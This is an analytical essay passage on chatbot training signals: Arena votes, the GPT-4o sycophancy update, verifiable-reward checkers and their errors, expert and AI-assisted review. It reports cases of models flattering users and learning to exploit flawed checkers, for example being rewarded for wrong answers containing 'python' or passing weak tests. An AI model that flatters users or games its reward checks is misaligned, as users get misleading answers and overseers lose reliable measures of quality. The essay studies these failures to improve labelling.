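Developers also use votes to choose which version of a model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena in a single month before it released Llama 4. Arena responded that any developer can test several versions and that picking a lucky score gives only a small advantage. It estimated this at about 11 points, or a 51.6% win rate, after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the advantage disappears as fresh votes arrive.

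Fresh votes remove luck, but not a lasting preference for style. Suppose 27 versions were equally accurate and differed only in presentation, and their true Arena scores typically varied by 20 points around the average. The most popular version would be expected to lead the average one by about 40 points, enough to win 56% of battles between them. Arena wrote that any substantial gain in score must come from "substantial model improvements". That is true if an improvement means an answer that visitors like better, but such an answer needn't be more accurate.

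The version of a model that does well on Arena also isn't always the one that people get. *The Leaderboard Illusion* warns about this and cites Llama 4 Maverick, whose Arena version differed from the one Meta released. The case shows why a developer might tailor a model to the length, layout and tone that voters like. It doesn't show whether the Arena version gave more wrong answers than the released one, because a difference in votes could come from either style or accuracy.

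### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented case of user feedback changing a widely used chatbot is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse.

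In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI's own account is more cautious about blaming the feedback. Without a version of the model that left out only the feedback signal, it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

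The company had tested the update on a small group of users before releasing it. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these users preferred its answers to those of the other candidates and were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. After the release, other users quickly complained. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

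In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to change its training and evaluations and to add ways for users to give feedback before a release. More feedback of the same kind might not have caught this problem, since the users who tried the update had liked it. It would be more useful for OpenAI to ask people to look for specific faults, or to look for them itself.

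The case shows that user feedback can reward flattery. It doesn't measure how often the update gave wrong answers to factual, mathematical or programming questions, or whether users accepted more of them. OpenAI says its evaluations, which included mathematics and coding, generally looked good, but they would not have measured whether the remaining mistakes had become more convincing.

A model can become more flattering and more capable at the same time. After the withdrawal, OpenAI returned to a version from March that had improved at mathematics, science and coding, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that this version was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto that spring or summer that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. The claim was false, but he evidently couldn't check it and might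 well have rated the answer highly. A single conversation can't show that training on feedback caused the false answer, or how common such answers were.

### Training on side-by-side choices

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on comparisons much like Arena's. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that it did this millions of times a day and that the choices were a large part of why people liked GPT-4o so much. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Arena has collected 82 million votes in total, so ChatGPT may well be a larger source of such choices.

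The people who spoke to the Journal said that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. Wen and colleagues' models similarly won more approval with hardly any gain in accuracy. But the Journal gives no figures and doesn't mention a decline, so its account is evidence that popularity can rise without ability, not that wrong answers became more frequent or more persuasive. OpenAI could test whether the signals have either effect by training two copies of a model, one with the signals and one without, and having people judge both copies' answers to questions with known answers.

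Success with users led engineers to keep relying on the signals in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. Even after the company withdrew the April update, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a memo that December and wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of leaderboards such as LMArena, according to Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*.

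## Other ways to label answers that a crowd cannot check

Developers can use a program to check the answers to some questions instead of relying on users' votes. For other questions, they can pay experts or give ordinary judges some help. Labels from these methods cost more than votes or cover fewer questions, and they also contain errors.

### Answers that a program can check

A verifiable reward is a training signal that a program computes without human opinion, by checking an answer with an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker. For the question about Saturn's second-largest moon, the program could give 1 point to an answer that names Rhea and 0 to any other, including the accurate paragraph about Iapetus.

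In a common version of this training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If correct answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and two out of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above the average and become more likely, while the wrong ones are 0.25 below it and become less likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, explains that a developer who can check the answer doesn't need to show the model how to reach it.

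DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method popular. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the method's errors and report that most open reasoning models now depend on it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) calls it the dominant way to improve a model's mathematical reasoning after initial training.

Checkers also make mistakes. For example, a simple rule may reject a correct answer because the model wrote 0.5 and the answer key has 1/2. The table gives examples from the studies in the review.

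| Checker | More common mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that compare a final answer with a key | Rejecting correct answers | Rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science |
| Test suite for code | Accepting wrong programs | Known wrong repairs passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks |
| AI model that compares an answer with a key | Accepting wrong answers | Accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones |

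Random mistakes can do surprisingly little harm. If a checker accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and rejects a share *b* of correct ones, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b. Flipping 40% of the rewards reduces the difference to 0.2, yet in one study a model's score on a mathematics test rose from 5% to 72% under those conditions, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Other models are less robust, and one collapsed when researchers flipped 30%.

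As with votes, consistent mistakes can do far more damage, because a model can learn to cause them. When researchers made a checker reward wrong answers containing the word "python", the model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

A model doesn't always learn to exploit a weak checker. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained copies of a small model on 250 programming tasks. Some copies earned rewards for passing the original tests, about three per task, and others for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points, but the two groups' accuracy on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points. Nearly half of the 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of faulty program, and training didn't make them more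 common.

Wen and colleagues found the opposite. When they rewarded a model for passing the two easiest tests, its wrong programs became harder for people to catch. Their model was several times larger than Zhang's, which had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps. Zhang acknowledges that larger models or longer training might produce a different result.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that the information available during training, including the rewards, is generally not enough to detect which accepted answers are wrong, so someone has to audit a sample for correctness. In the paper's experiments, auditing only some of the answers reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers.

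Also, many checks can show only that an answer is wrong, as *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. The insurance function that charged $146.00 for 73 days would pass any test that didn't include the contract's leap-year rule.

Most questions that people ask a chatbot have no answer key. Even among Arena prompts tagged as mathematics, only 35% had a definite answer. One substitute is to have an AI judge mark answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, a weak judge wrongly credited 10% of unmet criteria for medical answers. Training made this worse, raising the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong from 39% early on to 65% later.

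Another substitute treats the model's own most common answer as correct. This is a crowd vote among copies of one model, and it fails, as Condorcet's theorem predicts, when the voters share a mistake. In one training run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising. In another study, adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented this kind of collapse, but only when the researchers chose the problems carefully instead of at random.

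### Experts with time

In 2026, Surge AI launched Antidote, a leaderboard that replaces Arena's visitors with experts. The announcement openly advertises the company's own human ratings, but the method addresses a real problem. Lawyers grade legal reasoning and doctors grade medical advice, using prompts from their own past work. They often know how the matter turned out, which helps them recognise errors in a way that a visitor with a new question can't. The company says they run the code, open the citations and sometimes spend hours on one answer.

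In one of its examples, a model answered a question about dopamine receptors with links to real medical papers. Experts in pharmacology and neuroscience opened the links and found that the papers had nothing to do with the claims. In Search Arena, by contrast, irrelevant citations helped an answer about as much as supporting ones did. In another example, a rater used local knowledge instead of professional training. The rater lived near Latham, New York, and found that most of the nearby restaurants a model had listed didn't exist.

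These examples show what a careful reader can catch, but Surge AI gives no figures for how often Antidote's experts miss errors or disagree with one another. The experts also grade taste and candour, so Antidote's rankings don't measure accuracy alone. At launch the leaderboard covered everyday use, with medicine, law and engineering planned for later.

Other studies show that experts miss many errors. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Noticing an error didn't always affect their own ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a wrong assessment and 17% after seeing a correct one. Judging teaching is more subjective than checking a sum, so these rates may not apply to mathematics, where the graders of AI-written proofs were about 90%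 accurate.

Expert checking is also slow. In an OpenAI study of code review, experienced contractors took about fifty minutes per answer. At that pace, checking both answers in each of the 2,773 Arena mathematics battles would take about 4,600 hours, more than two years of full-time work.

### Critiques written by AI

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI model could help reviewers by pointing out possible mistakes. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

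CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' short reviews, and partly to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs. For errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

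The model's critiques also described bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique found more problems than contractors working alone. Their critiques included fewer imaginary problems than the model's own, but were no more comprehensive.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". A reviewer who read the critiques agreed that 24% of the answers CriticGPT flagged had a serious problem. Without critiques, a second reviewer found serious problems in only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference comes from selection, because the 24% covers only flagged answers. The researchers didn't train a chatbot on the improved labels, and they warn that critics could add consistent biases.

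Later work suggests that the form of the help matters a great deal. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, and paid participants working without the AI were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote of the participants was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

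The researchers then showed people different parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. Seeing its reasoning and verdict helped people when the verdict was right and misled them when it was wrong. Search results and quoted evidence, without any verdict, worked better:

| | AI verdict was right | AI verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| People who saw only the evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |

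The small gain when the AI was wrong could be due to chance, but the evidence did no harm. In a further experiment, several people judged each difficult sentence with this help, which brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Even perfect human judgement on those 280 sentences would have raised it only to about 93.5%, because the AI also made some high-confidence mistakes on the other sentences.

As the participants gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the whole set rose to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped them. Showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them significantly less accurate on the difficult sentences. Debate, in which people saw opposing arguments, had avoided this over-reliance in the earlier experiments but hadn't improved accuracy.

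Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) got weaker results from a broader test in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. They used questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, reading long texts and spotting deception. Dividing the questions between people and GPT-5-mini by confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which ones.

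The researchers showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points when the AI was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain was statistically uncertain. So most of the benefit came from people adopting good suggestions rather than catching bad ones.

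These results favour showing a quoted table of diameters, rather than a critic's verdict, to a voter who hasn't checked the size of Saturn's moons. But even good evidence about an unfamiliar proof may do little to help a voter who can't follow it.

### Checking the voters

Arenas can also try to collect better votes. Huang and colleagues, who ran RSI Arena, counted a vote only if the visitor had enough time to read both answers. They dropped all votes from browsers that mostly failed this test and removed other noisy votes. In the first round, 1,291 of 1,685 votes (77%) remained. As an attention check, they also included battles in which one answer was off-topic, and visitors passed 100 times out of 102.

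Such checks are easy to run and remove careless votes, but they can't remove votes from careful readers who don't know the subject. A visitor who reads both answers can see that one is off-topic, but may still not know that Rhea is larger than Iapetus. After the filtering, the longer answer still usually won, though the researchers didn't measure how often it was the wrong one.

Removing careless votes can even make the labels slightly worse when most attentive visitors choose the wrong answer, because random votes pull the correct answer's share toward 50%. Suppose 23% of the votes on mixed pairs are random and a filter removes exactly those. If attentive visitors choose the correct answer 74% of the time, its share of the votes rises from 68% to 74%. But if the wrong answer is so persuasive that they choose correctly only 44% of the time, the correct answer's share falls from 45% to 44%.

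A site could instead ask visitors whether they knew the answer or had looked it up. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 30% of voters know the answer and choose correctly 95% of the time, while the rest choose correctly 65% of the time. Keeping only the informed votes would raise accuracy from 74% to 95% but discard 70% of the votes. If a third of the uninformed voters wrongly said they knew, accuracy would reach only 82%. This overconfidence is plausible because the developers who overlooked security flaws never reported low confidence.

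An "I can't tell" button would spare honest visitors from guessing, but people may not use it much. Contractors in the CriticGPT study could decline tasks but declined only 4% of them, typically because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken. Jain and colleagues offered participants the option "Can't confidently assess" but asked them to avoid it and counted it as an error. To get honest abstentions, an arena would have to do the opposite and tell visitors that abstaining is useful.

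Both measures also change which questions get labels. People who are testing a model would keep voting, while people who asked because they didn't know the answer would drop out. The remaining votes would be more accurate but would cover fewer of the questions people need a chatbot for.

### Separating style from facts in training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) changes how a chatbot learns from pairs of answers. It trains the chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model, by making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. If the two answers differ in both style and facts, the chatbot learns from both differences.

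*Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) reports this problem in teaching models new facts. In each pair, the chosen answer was a correct reference answer and the rejected one was the model's own. In one dataset, about two thirds of the rejected answers were also factually correct and differed from the reference only in length and wording. Ordinary DPO made the model less likely to give these correct answers, as well as the wrong ones.

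In their method, an AI judge first separates the pairs that differ in facts from those that differ only in style. Training then reverses the preference in the style-only pairs. If a share p of all pairs differ in facts, each reversed pair gets the weight

w = p / (1 − p)

With two factual pairs and three style-only pairs, w is 2/3. The factual pairs push the model towards the reference style with a total strength of 2, and the reversed style-only pairs push it away with a total strength of 3 × 2/3, which is also 2. The pressure on style cancels at the start of training, while the pressure to correct the facts remains.

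On questions about stories that the model had to answer from memory, the best result with this method was 59.2%, up from 56.2% before preference training. Ordinary DPO never rose clearly above that starting point, and a method that corrected only for length reached 57.3%. On a test that asked for older and newer versions of changing facts, this method raised accuracy from 88.5% to 98.2%, whereas ordinary DPO lowered it to 73.8%. An AI judge scored this second test, and each method had only one training run.

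The method can't repair Arena's votes by itself, because it assumes that the chosen answer is correct. If a visitor chose Iapetus, the judge would find a factual difference between the answers, and training would push the model towards Iapetus as usual. The method also assumes that chosen and rejected answers differ in style in the same way throughout the data, but Arena's visitors don't choose so consistently. In mathematics battles with two correct answers, about half of the winners were concise and half were elaborate.

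### Dividing the work between crowd and checker

No source of labels does everything well, so developers could use crowd votes for what users can judge, such as clarity, tone and usefulness, and get labels for correctness from another source. Users know best whether an explanation made sense to them. A program that checks final answers does not measure this, and training on its results alone can produce unpleasant answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned only from rule-based rewards, mixed languages in its answers. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 with verifiable rewards first and used examples and preferences later to improve its language.

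Many developers already divide training in roughly this way. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes rule-based rewards as the main method for mathematics and logic, while reward models trained on preferences handle open-ended prompts. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes using rules to check logic, code and instruction following, and AI models to check answers in science and mathematics. For other prompts, a reward model trained on preferences compares the answer with a fixed reference answer. StepFun also penalizes length and gives no reward to answers with invented citations or overconfident claims.

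Such a division could work with votes in the Arena mathematics battles. The two AI graders would decide which answers are correct, and visitors' votes would count only where correctness doesn't settle which answer is better.

| Graders' verdict | Battles | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers correct | About 1,440 | The visitor's vote, as a judgement of presentation |
| One correct, one wrong | About 490 | The graders |
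| Both wrong | About 210 | No winner |
| Graders disagree | 630 | An expert, or no label |

The graders would overturn at most about 130 of the visitors' choices. At fifty minutes an answer, experts would need about 1,050 hours for the disputed battles instead of 4,600 for all of them. Unlike style control, this arrangement keeps people's preferences about presentation when both answers are correct. If both graders made the same mistake, it would still end up in the labels.

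The strongest reason to doubt this division is that many prompts mix the two kinds of judgement. A parent who asks how much medicine to give a child may rate an answer as useful because it is clear and states a definite dose. If the dose is wrong, the answer is dangerous and the rating is wrong too. Asking separate questions about accuracy and usefulness may not solve this. When mathematicians and students rated AI help with proofs, their ratings for correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.83.

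Preferences from votes on checked answers can also carry over to unchecked ones. If voters choosing between correct answers consistently prefer the more detailed one, a reward model trained on those votes will also favour detail in answers about law or history, where nobody has checked whether the details are true. The developer has kept false answers out of the training labels but has still taught the chatbot a style that can make false answers more convincing.

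There is also no obvious way to combine the two judgements of an answer. If any false claim cancels the whole reward, an answer with nine useful facts and one wrong date gets no more than a completely wrong one, and the chatbot may learn to say very little. If accuracy only adds to the reward, as the factuality weight does in Arena's ranking, a popular presentation can outweigh a serious error. A rubric can give a wrong dose more weight than a wrong date, but someone has to know enough to write it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models scored 32.0 on a health test when trained on rubrics written without reference answers, and 35.9 when the rubric writers had them. A better judge would not have closed that gap, because the fault was in the rubrics.
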